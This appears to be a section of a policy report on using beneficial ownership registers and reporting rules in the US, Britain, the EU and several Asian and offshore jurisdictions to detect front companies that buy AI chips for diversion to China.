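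In 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. Liskow's *FinCEN Removes Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2025) explains that the exemption applies "regardless of ownership", so a Chinese investor can own all of a Delaware company without appearing in FinCEN's database. Several of the alleged front companies in recent chip prosecutions were American, and the reporting requirement no longer covers such companies. Even before the exemption, a company formed before 2024 had until January 2025 to file, so it could have exported chips throughout 2024 without naming its owners.

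The third company is still required to report but can probably avoid it. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* points out that a foreign company can form an American subsidiary and transfer its US business to it. The subsidiary is exempt because it is American, and the parent no longer needs its own registration. The companies that report under the present rule are therefore mainly those that haven't taken legal advice or have nothing to hide.

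A company's ownership report to FinCEN did not show what the company bought. An investigator who already suspected a company could look up its owners, but could not search the database for companies buying Nvidia servers. A chip filing would put the owner and the purchase in the same record, as filings under FinCEN's orders on home purchases did.

### The people behind cash home purchases

In January 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in a property's ownership, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Lenders already had to look for signs of money laundering, but a cash buyer could avoid lenders. The first orders covered homes above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami-Dade County. The insurer reported the purchase, the company and anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company.

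FinCEN repeatedly renewed and widened the orders. By the end of 2018 they applied to homes costing $300,000 or more in a dozen metropolitan areas. At first the orders missed purchases paid for entirely by wire transfer, an ordinary way to pay for a house, because FinCEN lacked the power to cover them until Congress changed the law in 2017.

FinCEN considered the early results useful. It reported in 2017 that about 30 percent of the purchases involved someone already named in a suspicious activity report from a bank or other business. Such a report is only a tip and may concern an innocent person, but a match helps investigators decide where to look. Supporters of a chip filing expect the same benefit from comparing owners' names with BIS's files.

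Researchers disagree about whether the orders also kept secretive buyers away. *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) compared home sales in places under the orders with sales elsewhere, before and after the orders began. It found that cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 percent and that luxury home prices weakened. It concluded that many of the missing buyers had used companies to stay anonymous.

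Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) reached a different result in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property*. They used a large set of American property records and relied on FinCEN having extended the orders to different counties at different times. If disclosure deterred buyers, cash purchases by companies should have fallen in each group of counties as the orders took effect there. The researchers found no clear fall and suggested that a lack of checking and enforcement might explain why.

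Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Deeds don't record whether FinCEN's orders covered a sale, so researchers have to infer a cash purchase from the absence of a mortgage and a company buyer from the buyer's name. The choice of comparison also matters, because the market for luxury flats in Miami and Manhattan was already cooling around 2016 for reasons unrelated to FinCEN. Comparing it with calmer markets could make the orders' effect look larger than it was.

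Buyers could lawfully avoid the first orders by wiring the money, which is another reason to doubt the larger estimate. A fall of 70 percent would mean that many buyers did not know this or feared attention anyway. The later study also covers more of the orders' expansion. It therefore seems the better guide. It found no clear effect on purchases, but the names could still have been useful to the police.

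The later study gives reason to doubt that a chip filing would deter nominees like Ms Ong. If rich home buyers carried on much as before, perhaps because they expected nobody to check, chip smugglers may do the same.

In August 2024 FinCEN issued a permanent nationwide rule meant to replace the temporary orders. It covered homes of any price that companies and trusts buy without a mortgage. Title companies challenged the rule in court, and FinCEN postponed its start from December 2025 to March 2026.

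### What banks ask their business customers

Under FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule, American banks have had to identify the owners of business customers since 2018. When a company opens an account, the bank asks it to name anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who controls it, such as its chief executive. Since the exemption, the Treasury has treated the information banks collect as an alternative way to learn who owns American companies.

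The rule uses "verify" narrowly. A bank must verify that the person exists and is who the customer says, usually by checking an identity document. It may generally accept the customer's word that this person is the owner, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that claim. A bank that took a copy of Ms Ong's passport would have complied. If BIS told chip sellers to verify owners without defining the word, they might check only identity, as banks generally do.

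FinCEN loosened the rule in February 2026. Banks no longer have to ask about ownership every time an existing customer opens another account. They must still ask when a customer opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer, and whenever their own risk procedures require it.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed three changes to the rule, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes:

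- It would make the February relief permanent.
- It would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work, if other risk factors justify it.
- It would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who cannot get a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale welcomes the first change because it sees little value in collecting the same answers repeatedly. That is true if the owners stay the same, but if Mr Hu bought an American company a month after it opened its account, the bank might not learn about him when the company opened a second one. The other two changes respond to an executive order largely about unlawful immigration, and neither would help a bank discover that an owner was acting for someone else.

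GAO mentions two other limits, both of which matter for chips. Some transactions do not go through a bank that the rule covers, and investigators can obtain the banks' records only in certain circumstances. Kelapa would probably pay from an account in Malaysia, and the American rule does not require a Malaysian bank to identify Kelapa's owners. The seller's bank in the United States would have a file on the seller but would see only the name of the company that sent the payment.

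Banks have one advantage over FinCEN and chip sellers. Their payment records can point to the real customer, as the front-company cases suggest.

### Adapting the lessons to chips

BIS has an advantage over FinCEN because its rules apply to American chips wherever they go. FinCEN could require a report only from a company that had formed or registered in the United States, whereas BIS can require one from a Malaysian reseller or buyer as a condition of handling the chips. BIS is weaker inside the United States, where reports under the original Act would have covered the American front companies.

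Cost should be less of an obstacle to a chip rule than it was to the Act. A family plumbing firm had to report under the Act just because it existed, and it got nothing in return. A chip filing would apply only to companies making a valuable purchase. FinCEN estimated that reporting would cost a company with a complex structure about $2,600, which is roughly 1 percent of the price of one AI server in the Georgia case. The seller's checks would add to that, and a complex international group could cost far more to trace than FinCEN assumed. But opponents would struggle to present the rule as a burden on millions of small businesses.

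The constitutional objection would be weaker too. The Republican attorneys general say the Act intrudes on the states' traditional power over companies, but states have no comparable claim to regulate exports of AI chips. The likelier threat is a trade negotiation like the one that led BIS to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

A law would be harder to trade away than a BIS rule, but the Act shows that a law's wording matters. Congress gave the Treasury a general power to exempt companies, and the Treasury used it to exempt almost all of them. A chip law could allow exemptions only for listed reasons, or make them expire unless Congress renewed them. Even these limits would not guarantee enforcement, since the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against American companies more than three weeks before it changed the rule.

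Support in Congress may matter more than clever drafting. Open Ownership stresses that the Act had broad support when it passed. In a comment letter, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, describes it as "tucked into" a large defence bill that became law over President Trump's veto. Both descriptions can be true, because members who vote for such a bill are not necessarily committed to every part of it. Few defended the Act's deadlines four years later. A chip filing requirement that Congress debated and passed separately might last longer.

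BIS could also avoid building a database before anyone is ready to use it. It could begin with the largest orders and the five countries where it already requires licences, give its investigators access from the first day, and add smaller orders once their searches produce leads. Buyers could split their orders to stay below the threshold, so the first stage would have to be short.

False answers deserve more attention than they got in any of the three programmes. FinCEN relied on the company's certification, and banks can usually rely on the customer's. Penalties for lying help only if someone occasionally checks the answers. BIS could pick a few filings at random each month and ask for supporting evidence, such as payment records and shareholder agreements. Export control law already allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, compared with two under the Act, so it would be a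 stronger deterrent to people whom prosecutors could reach.

The biggest difference between chips and homes is timing. Title insurers could report a purchase up to 30 days after it closed, because the house would still be there when an investigator read the report. A server could be in China by then, so BIS would need the owner's name early enough for someone to act on it before the chips left the seller. A chip filing would therefore disrupt honest buyers more than the property orders did, because a slow answer could delay a delivery.

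It would also be harder to find out whether a chip filing worked. Researchers could test the property orders because deeds are public and FinCEN had extended the orders to some counties before others. Chip sales are confidential, so BIS would have to do the comparison itself or give outside researchers access to its records. If BIS introduced the filing in some countries first, it could check whether suspicious chip orders fell in those countries and whether they rose by a similar amount in countries that did not yet require it.

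## Whether registers abroad can confirm who owns a buyer

BIS could compare what a buyer says about its owners with what the buyer has told its own government. Many countries now require companies to report their beneficial owners to an ownership register, a government database that may be public or restricted. If Kelapa Servers names Ms Ong to BIS and somebody else to the Malaysian registrar, at least one statement is wrong. But BIS or the seller must be able to see the foreign entry, and a match is weak evidence if the registrar accepted whatever Kelapa wrote without checking it.

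### Britain's identity checks

Britain introduced its ownership rules in 2016, according to Gowling WLG's *Understanding ECCTA compulsory identity verification for PSCs*, and anyone can search the register online for free. The law calls the owners "people with significant control". *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide from the British registrar, Companies House, says that such a person may hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without formally owning anything. The last of these would cover Mr Hu.

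For most of the register's history, Companies House had very little power to question what companies sent it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness counted about 4,000 listed owners who were under two years old. Most of these entries probably had mistyped dates of birth, but a simple automatic check would have caught them. Counts like this find only entries that are obviously wrong. An entry that names a plausible adult nominee looks the same as a true one, so nobody can tell from the register alone how many real owners are missing.

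Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which began the most extensive reform of UK company law in nearly 200 years, according to Solicitors Journal's *Progress in cleaning up Companies House*. In March 2024, Companies House gained the power to query and reject information. Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control have also had to prove their identity through the government's login service or an authorised firm. A new company's directors must do this before the company can be formed, and its owners must do it within 14 days afterwards. Existing directors and owners had deadlines spread over a year.

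Around 90 percent of live companies had complied by the end of that year, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, puts the share at 88.1 percent on 11 November, with another 11.4 percent "on a route towards compliance or enforcement". Britain has roughly five million companies, so that 11.4 percent is probably more than half a million.

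The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, and Companies House also identified 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. The corrections amount to about 0.6 percent of the over 12 million appointments it had verified. That figure counts only wrong details about people who came forward. It leaves out owners whom companies never named, so it is not an error rate for the ownership register.

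An identity check would not expose Ms Ong either, since she would pass with her own passport, as she would at an American bank. The check only stops people from inventing owners or using a stranger's name.

Penalties have begun on a small scale. A director who acts without verifying their identity now breaks the law, and an owner who fails to verify may also commit an offence (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Essential Corporate News*, 2025). The Insolvency Service, a government agency, brought the first prosecutions, which ended in fines for three directors in September 2026 (Young, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*, 2026). Companies House also plans to add a note to the public register when someone misses the legal deadline. A chip seller anywhere could see that note without needing permission and treat it as a warning sign.

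### The EU court ruling

A 2018 EU directive also required member states to open their ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down on 22 November 2022. The case came from Luxembourg, where a company and an individual owner had objected to publication. The court held that showing owners' details to anyone seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. Britain, which had left the EU, kept its register open.

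The judges accepted that journalists and groups campaigning against money laundering could have a "legitimate interest" in the information. A 2024 EU directive builds on that idea by opening the registers to people who can demonstrate such an interest. Malta's version came into force on 10 July 2025, according to Chambers' *The Companies Act (Register of Beneficial Owners) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025*.

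The directive also lists people whom registrars should presume to qualify, and member states had until July 2026 to apply that list. It includes journalists, campaigners, and anyone who is likely to enter into a transaction with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes that generate the laundered money.

A US chip seller might fit that description if it were selling to a Maltese company. Its claim would be weaker if the Maltese company were only the parent of a Malaysian buyer, because the seller would have no transaction with the parent. The seller would also have to explain why looking for a hidden Chinese customer counts as avoiding money laundering. The two overlap, since smugglers have to move their profits, but a registrar could reasonably reject that argument.

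BIS would have more difficulty. The directive's list includes foreign counterparts of Europe's anti-money-laundering authorities, which describes FinCEN much better than an export control agency. BIS would probably need FinCEN or the Justice Department to request the entry, or a European police force to look it up as part of a joint investigation.

### Singapore and Malaysia

The registers that matter most for chips are in the buyers' countries. FATF, the body that sets standards against money laundering, also assesses how well countries apply them. Its two most relevant assessments are *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) and *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025).

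| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an owner | Anyone with more than 25%, or significant control | Anyone with 20% or more, or effective control |
| Who files | The company, often through a service firm | The company, through its secretary |
| Who verifies | The service firm when it forms the company; the regulator audits fewer than 1% | The company or its secretary |
| Who may look | Government authorities | Malaysian authorities, banks and similar firms, and the owner |
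| Nominees | Central registers of nominee directors and shareholders since mid-2025 | The company must report the person behind the nominee |
| FATF on effectiveness | Moderate | Moderate |
| FATF on the rules for companies | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |

"Moderate" is the third of four grades for effectiveness, above only "low".

**Singapore's** company regulator, ACRA, has run a central ownership register since 2020. About 91 percent of companies and limited liability partnerships have filed, and the authorities can search the entries immediately. The public can see only a company's basic records, for a small fee.

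ACRA does not verify an owner's name before adding it to the register. It relies on corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients, to check owners at the start. A foreigner without a Singapore digital identity must use one of these firms and appoint a local resident as a director. FATF found that ACRA had not inspected 45 percent of the firms during the review period, though all of those were rated medium-low or low risk.

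Later checks are rare. ACRA has audited the ownership information of less than 1 percent of the companies and partnerships on the register. If the register included 20 front companies and ACRA had audited a random 1 percent of it, there would be an 82 percent chance that it had audited none of the 20.

Some entries do not name a person. In December 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1 percent of the register, had listed only foreign corporations as their beneficial owners. If Kelapa had a Singapore parent that did this, its entry might read "Pelican Holdings", and a Singapore investigator would have to ask another government who owned Pelican.

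The Ministry of Law's *Oral Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law Mr Murali Pillai* (2026) defended Singapore's system in Parliament, saying that companies must verify their ownership information periodically and that ACRA carries out risk-based audits. According to FATF, however, companies must send each listed controller a notice at least once a year but do not have to verify who the controllers are or trace the ultimate owner, and ACRA's audits do not target riskier lines of business. On FATF's account, a company could meet its annual duty by asking Ms Ong whether she was still its owner and filing her answer.

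Nominees are common in Singapore for lawful reasons, because many foreign founders need a resident director. Companies have had to keep their own lists of nominee directors since 2017 and of nominee shareholders since 2022. Central versions of these lists took effect only days before FATF's team arrived in July 2025, so the team could not assess them. It noted that Singapore had found it difficult to hold local nominee directors liable for a company's crimes.

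A foreign company can also bank or invest in Singapore without registering with ACRA, provided it doesn't carry on business there. Banks and other firms filed 9,252 suspicious transaction reports about such companies from 2020 to 2024, compared with 30,834 about ordinary companies. If Pelican paid for Kelapa's server from a Singapore account, the bank's file might be the only record in Singapore of who owned Pelican.

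FATF reports that in practice Singapore's own investigators go to banks and other regulated firms for ownership information instead of using ACRA's register. This is probably sensible, because a bank has checked the customer for its own protection and can also see the payments. Their practice also suggests that BIS should not expect much more from the register than Singapore's investigators do.

**Malaysia** has stricter written rules. The Companies Commission of Malaysia's *Guidelines for the Reporting Framework for Beneficial Ownership of Companies*, which took their current form in January 2025, cover anyone with at least 20 percent of the shares or votes, as well as people with no shares whose recommendations the board or the majority of shareholders always follow.

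The guidelines require the company to check the identity of the person it records and to check that this person is the beneficial owner. British identity checks and the US rule for banks cover only the person's identity. Under the guidelines, the company must rely on evidence such as certified identity documents and agreements, and keep it with the register at its registered office.

However, the company itself or its secretary does this checking, and the board is ultimately responsible. At Kelapa, the board follows Mr Hu's orders. An honest secretary might ask awkward questions about Pelican's finances, which gives the rule some value, but Mr Hu can choose the secretary. It is an offence to give false information or to ignore a notice in which the company asks who its owners are.

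A company that cannot identify its beneficial owner after sending at least two notices to the shareholders concerned must name a senior manager instead. It must also name a manager while it is still looking. An entry for Kelapa that lists only its managing director would therefore be lawful if Kelapa really couldn't identify its owner, and a reader would need to notice why the manager was listed. The guidelines require companies to record the reason.

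A new company has 60 days from the appointment of its secretary to obtain its owners' details, record them and send them to the registrar. A front company could order servers in that period, and a search would find no owner. A missing entry is not necessarily suspicious, but BIS could refuse to treat a company's ownership as confirmed until it has an entry.

AB magazine's *Improving corporate transparency* reported that only about 55 percent of active companies in Malaysia had met the ownership reporting requirements by July 2024, two months before the deadline. Labuan FSA's *Legal Persons Risk Assessment (LPRA) 2024*, a summary from the regulator of Malaysia's offshore financial centre, refers to "only minor gaps" in ownership reporting and nominee risk among domestic companies.

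FATF credited Malaysia with a strong understanding of how people misuse companies, but found that ownership information did not yet fully meet investigators' needs. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported from the full assessment that banks and other reporting institutions had trouble identifying beneficial owners and getting accurate, current information about them. These institutions are allowed to use the register, which suggests that outsiders would also struggle to identify owners.

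### What an outsider can see in Malaysia

Malaysia's *Companies (Access to the Register and Information Relating to Beneficial Ownership) Regulations* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2025) allow the registrar to supply ownership information to the central bank, any enforcement agency in Malaysia, institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, and public bodies buying goods or services. Neither BIS nor a US server builder falls into any of these groups. Transparency International Malaysia, an anti-corruption group, has objected to the restrictions.

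A seller can see ownership information only with written authorisation from the beneficial owner, who may also see their own information. A seller could ask Ms Ong for a signed authorisation, take it to the registrar and check that she is recorded as Kelapa's owner. When the service began, applicants went to a counter in the registrar's head office and paid 20 ringgit, about $5, for each company, according to The Edge Malaysia. The result shows the owner's name, the date they became an owner and the category of ownership.

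The authorisation covers only the person who signs it. If Kelapa had also registered Mr Hu, the seller would get Ms Ong's entry but not his. The check can therefore confirm that a named person is on the register, but not that the list of owners is complete, and a smuggler is likely to falsify the list by leaving an owner out.

Checking a foreign register could still catch a careless liar. If Kelapa told BIS that Ms Ong owned it and the registrar had no record of her, the seller would have good reason to stop the sale. The date an owner was registered could also help, since one listed a week before the order would deserve more questions than one listed for ten years.

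Anyone who receives information from Malaysia's registrar that differs from what they know must report the discrepancy within 30 days, and failing to do so is an offence. Malaysia would struggle to enforce this against a seller in California. But the duty could help BIS, because a seller's report would alert the registrar, which can order the company to correct its entry.

### Thailand and Indonesia

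Thailand has traditionally relied on shareholder lists, which companies file with the Department of Business Development and the public can obtain. The lists show legal owners, so they would show a nominee but not whom the nominee represents. Thai banks must look beyond the legal owners when they take on a customer, but a chip seller cannot see what they find.

Even so, a public list would have given the seller in the Georgia case somebody at the Thai companies to contact about the orders.

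Thailand restricts foreign ownership in many kinds of business, and its Foreign Business Act makes it a crime for a Thai to hold shares on a foreigner's behalf to get around the limits. The penalties include up to three years in prison. A Thai nominee for Mr Hu could therefore be prosecuted in Thailand, whatever BIS did. FATF's regional partner, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, assessed Thailand in 2017, before the US chip controls and before most of the region had ownership registers.

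Indonesia has an ownership register. A 2018 presidential regulation covers people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares, votes or profits, or who control it in other ways. Companies report these owners to the law ministry, usually with a notary's help, and a 2025 regulation gave notaries and the ministry a larger role in verifying the information. The ministry has also offered the public some access to owners' names, which would make it easier for a chip seller to check a buyer's ownership in Indonesia than in Singapore or Malaysia. FATF's 2023 assessment of Indonesia predates the new verification rules.

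Indonesia is stricter about nominees than its neighbours. Its investment law prohibits and voids agreements in which an investor holds shares in an Indonesian company on another person's behalf. If Mr Hu relied on such an agreement to control Nanas Hosting, his invented Indonesian company, he could not ask a court to enforce it, and the nominee could in principle keep the company and its 200 chips. He can avoid this by having a foreign company hold the Indonesian shares and a nominee own the foreign company, which gives smugglers one reason to add an offshore company.

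### The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands

Offshore centres have collected more ownership information in recent years, mainly under pressure from Britain and FATF. Since January 2025, companies in the British Virgin Islands have had to file the names of beneficial owners with stakes of 10 percent or more with the islands' registrar. Existing companies had until January 2026. A licensed local firm, the registered agent, collects and files the information. Pelican Holdings would therefore have a beneficial owner on file, probably Ms Ong.

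The public cannot freely search these entries. Under a 2016 arrangement, the British Virgin Islands must answer requests from British police within 24 hours, or within one hour in urgent cases. The arrangement does not extend to BIS. FATF added the islands to its list of places under increased monitoring in June 2025.

The Cayman Islands use a 25 percent threshold for beneficial ownership, and local service firms file the owners' details. Since February 2025, people with a legitimate interest have been able to apply for this information. These include anyone with an actual or potential business relationship with the company, if their purpose is to combat money laundering or related crimes. As in Malta, a chip seller dealing directly with a Cayman company would have to argue that its purpose qualifies. FATF removed the Cayman Islands from its monitoring list in October 2023.

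On paper, the British Virgin Islands now require disclosure of smaller ownership stakes than Singapore, Malaysia or Britain do. This fits the best experimental evidence on the companies that check who the owners are, though it may surprise readers who associate the islands with hidden ownership.

### The "Global Shell Games" experiment

Singapore and the offshore centres depend on the firms that form companies to ask who the client is. International standards require these firms to collect proof of identity from the real owner. To test whether the firms ask, Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to 3,773 of them in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*, posing as consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential.

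The researchers compiled their list by searching the web for terms such as "company formation" in every country. They then invented 21 consultants, each with a common name from his supposed home country, and sent 7,466 approaches in 2010 and 2011. Most firms received two, at least three months apart to make the test harder to notice. If a reply did not mention identity documents, the researchers asked directly what the firm needed.

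Chance decided which firm got which version of the email, so differences in the replies were probably due to the wording and not to the kind of firm. In a low-risk version, used for comparison, nothing about the client was suspicious. In others, he came from a country with high corruption and worked in government procurement, or had possible links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra to avoid the rules.

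In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. One firm answered a client with a terrorist profile by offering to form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

These are percentages of replies, and many firms never answered. Still, a smuggler needs only one willing firm. If firms ask for nothing in 22 percent of replies, and the replies are independent, a smuggler who gets ten replies has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one such offer.

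Surprisingly, firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and firms in poorer countries also did better. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later article by Allred, Findley and colleagues from the same project, covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found firms in rich countries less compliant. A firm in the British Virgin Islands might therefore insist on seeing Ms Ong's passport, while one in an American state might ask for nothing.

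Firms took little notice of risk. They were less likely to answer the client who looked corrupt than the ordinary client, but those that did answer were also less likely to ask him for certified documents. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money sharply reduced demands for certified documents.

This is evidence against a chip rule that relies on a warning printed on the form, but not against enforcement. In several countries that license and regulate these firms, the firms almost always asked for identification, presumably because they had learned that somebody would check.

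A second round in 2020 and 2021 involved about 5,400 comparable approaches, drawn from a larger pool of over 6,000 firms. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two rounds with a database of legal changes in 61 countries and territories between 1990 and 2015. Offshore centres had tightened their laws more than most large economies, consistent with their better results in the first round. But the stricter rules introduced around the world since then did not seem to have improved firms' behaviour, which may even have worsened.

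Those were initial results in a conference paper, and the emails went out before many of today's registers were working. Malaysia's current rules date from 2024 and the British Virgin Islands' register from 2025. The second round is good evidence that new rules can fail to change what firms do, but it cannot show whether these registers have failed.

Both rounds also set firms an easier test than Mr Hu would. The researchers tested whether a firm would ask its client for an identity document. A firm that did everything right would ask Ms Ong for hers, and she would send a genuine one. The experiment therefore measures how easily a client can hide without giving any name, which is probably harder than hiding behind someone else's real name.

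### Tracing Kelapa through three countries

Suppose Mr Hu puts a Singapore company, Egret Capital, between Kelapa and Pelican, and that Pelican is in the British Virgin Islands.

```
Mr Hu               gives the orders
  |  private agreement
Ms Ong              registered holder of the shares
  |  100%
Pelican Holdings    British Virgin Islands
  |  100%
Egret Capital       Singapore
  |  100%
Kelapa Servers      Malaysia, orders the server
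```

Kelapa tells BIS that Ms Ong is its beneficial owner, and every company in the chain has told its own registrar the same thing. The table shows who could confirm each link.

| Link | Seller | BIS | Local police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egret owns Kelapa | Yes, from Malaysian company records | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Kelapa has registered Ms Ong as owner | Only with her written authorisation | With her authorisation, or with Malaysia's help | Yes, in Malaysia |
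| Pelican owns Egret | Yes, from Singapore company records | Yes, in the same way | Yes |
| Egret has registered Ms Ong as controller | No | With Singapore's help | Yes, in Singapore |
| Ms Ong holds Pelican's shares | Only from papers the buyer supplies | With the islands' help | Yes, in the islands |
| Mr Hu gives the orders | No | Only by investigating | Only by investigating |

The seller can pay for two company searches and establish that Kelapa belongs to a Singapore company, which belongs to one in the British Virgin Islands. Beyond that, it has to rely on the buyer's documents. A certified copy of Pelican's share register would be better than a statement from Kelapa, but it would still list only Ms Ong.

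BIS can ask foreign governments who owns a buyer. Singapore's law ministry says the country answers straightforward requests for legal assistance in as little as three days and complex ones in about ten weeks on average. Because the public records already show which countries are involved, BIS could send all three requests on the same day. If each government took ten weeks, BIS would wait ten weeks instead of the roughly seven months needed to ask them one after another, but that is still a long time to hold up the sale of a server.

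Requests may also take longer elsewhere. FATF found that Malaysia had improved its legal framework for international cooperation but needed more progress before such assistance could fully support investigations and prosecutions. These channels also mainly serve criminal investigations, and BIS might have only a licence application and an unfamiliar name. A foreign government may not regard that as grounds for opening a confidential file.

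Police have the best access to ownership records, but only in their own country. Malaysian officers can read Kelapa's full entry and demand the supporting documents, but for Egret and Pelican they have to ask abroad, much as BIS does. They also need a reason to look at Kelapa. BIS will learn the names of many Malaysian buyers from its new licence requirement. It could offer Malaysia those names, which Malaysia has already asked for, in exchange for the names of the owners that those companies reported to the Malaysian register.

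Nothing in the first five rows would reveal Mr Hu. Kelapa, Egret and Pelican all name Ms Ong as their owner, and the three official registers would contain only what the companies reported, which Mr Hu controls. A seller who saw the same name in all three might wrongly think that they had confirmed her as the owner. To find Mr Hu, an investigator would need records of his payments to Ms Ong, their messages, or information from Ms Ong herself. These registers also wouldn't show the Chinese firm that will use the server.

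The registers would help more if Mr Hu made a mistake. He has to keep his story the same in three countries and on the chip filing, and update all four records whenever he replaces a nominee. If Ms Ong resigned and he changed only the Malaysian entry, the records would no longer match. BIS could check for such mistakes without waiting for foreign governments if it required high-risk buyers to include with their applications a signed authorisation for every register that accepts one. Malaysia's register already does, for about $5 a search. An honest owner would lose little by signing, and if a buyer refused, BIS would have a reason to ask why before the server left the seller.
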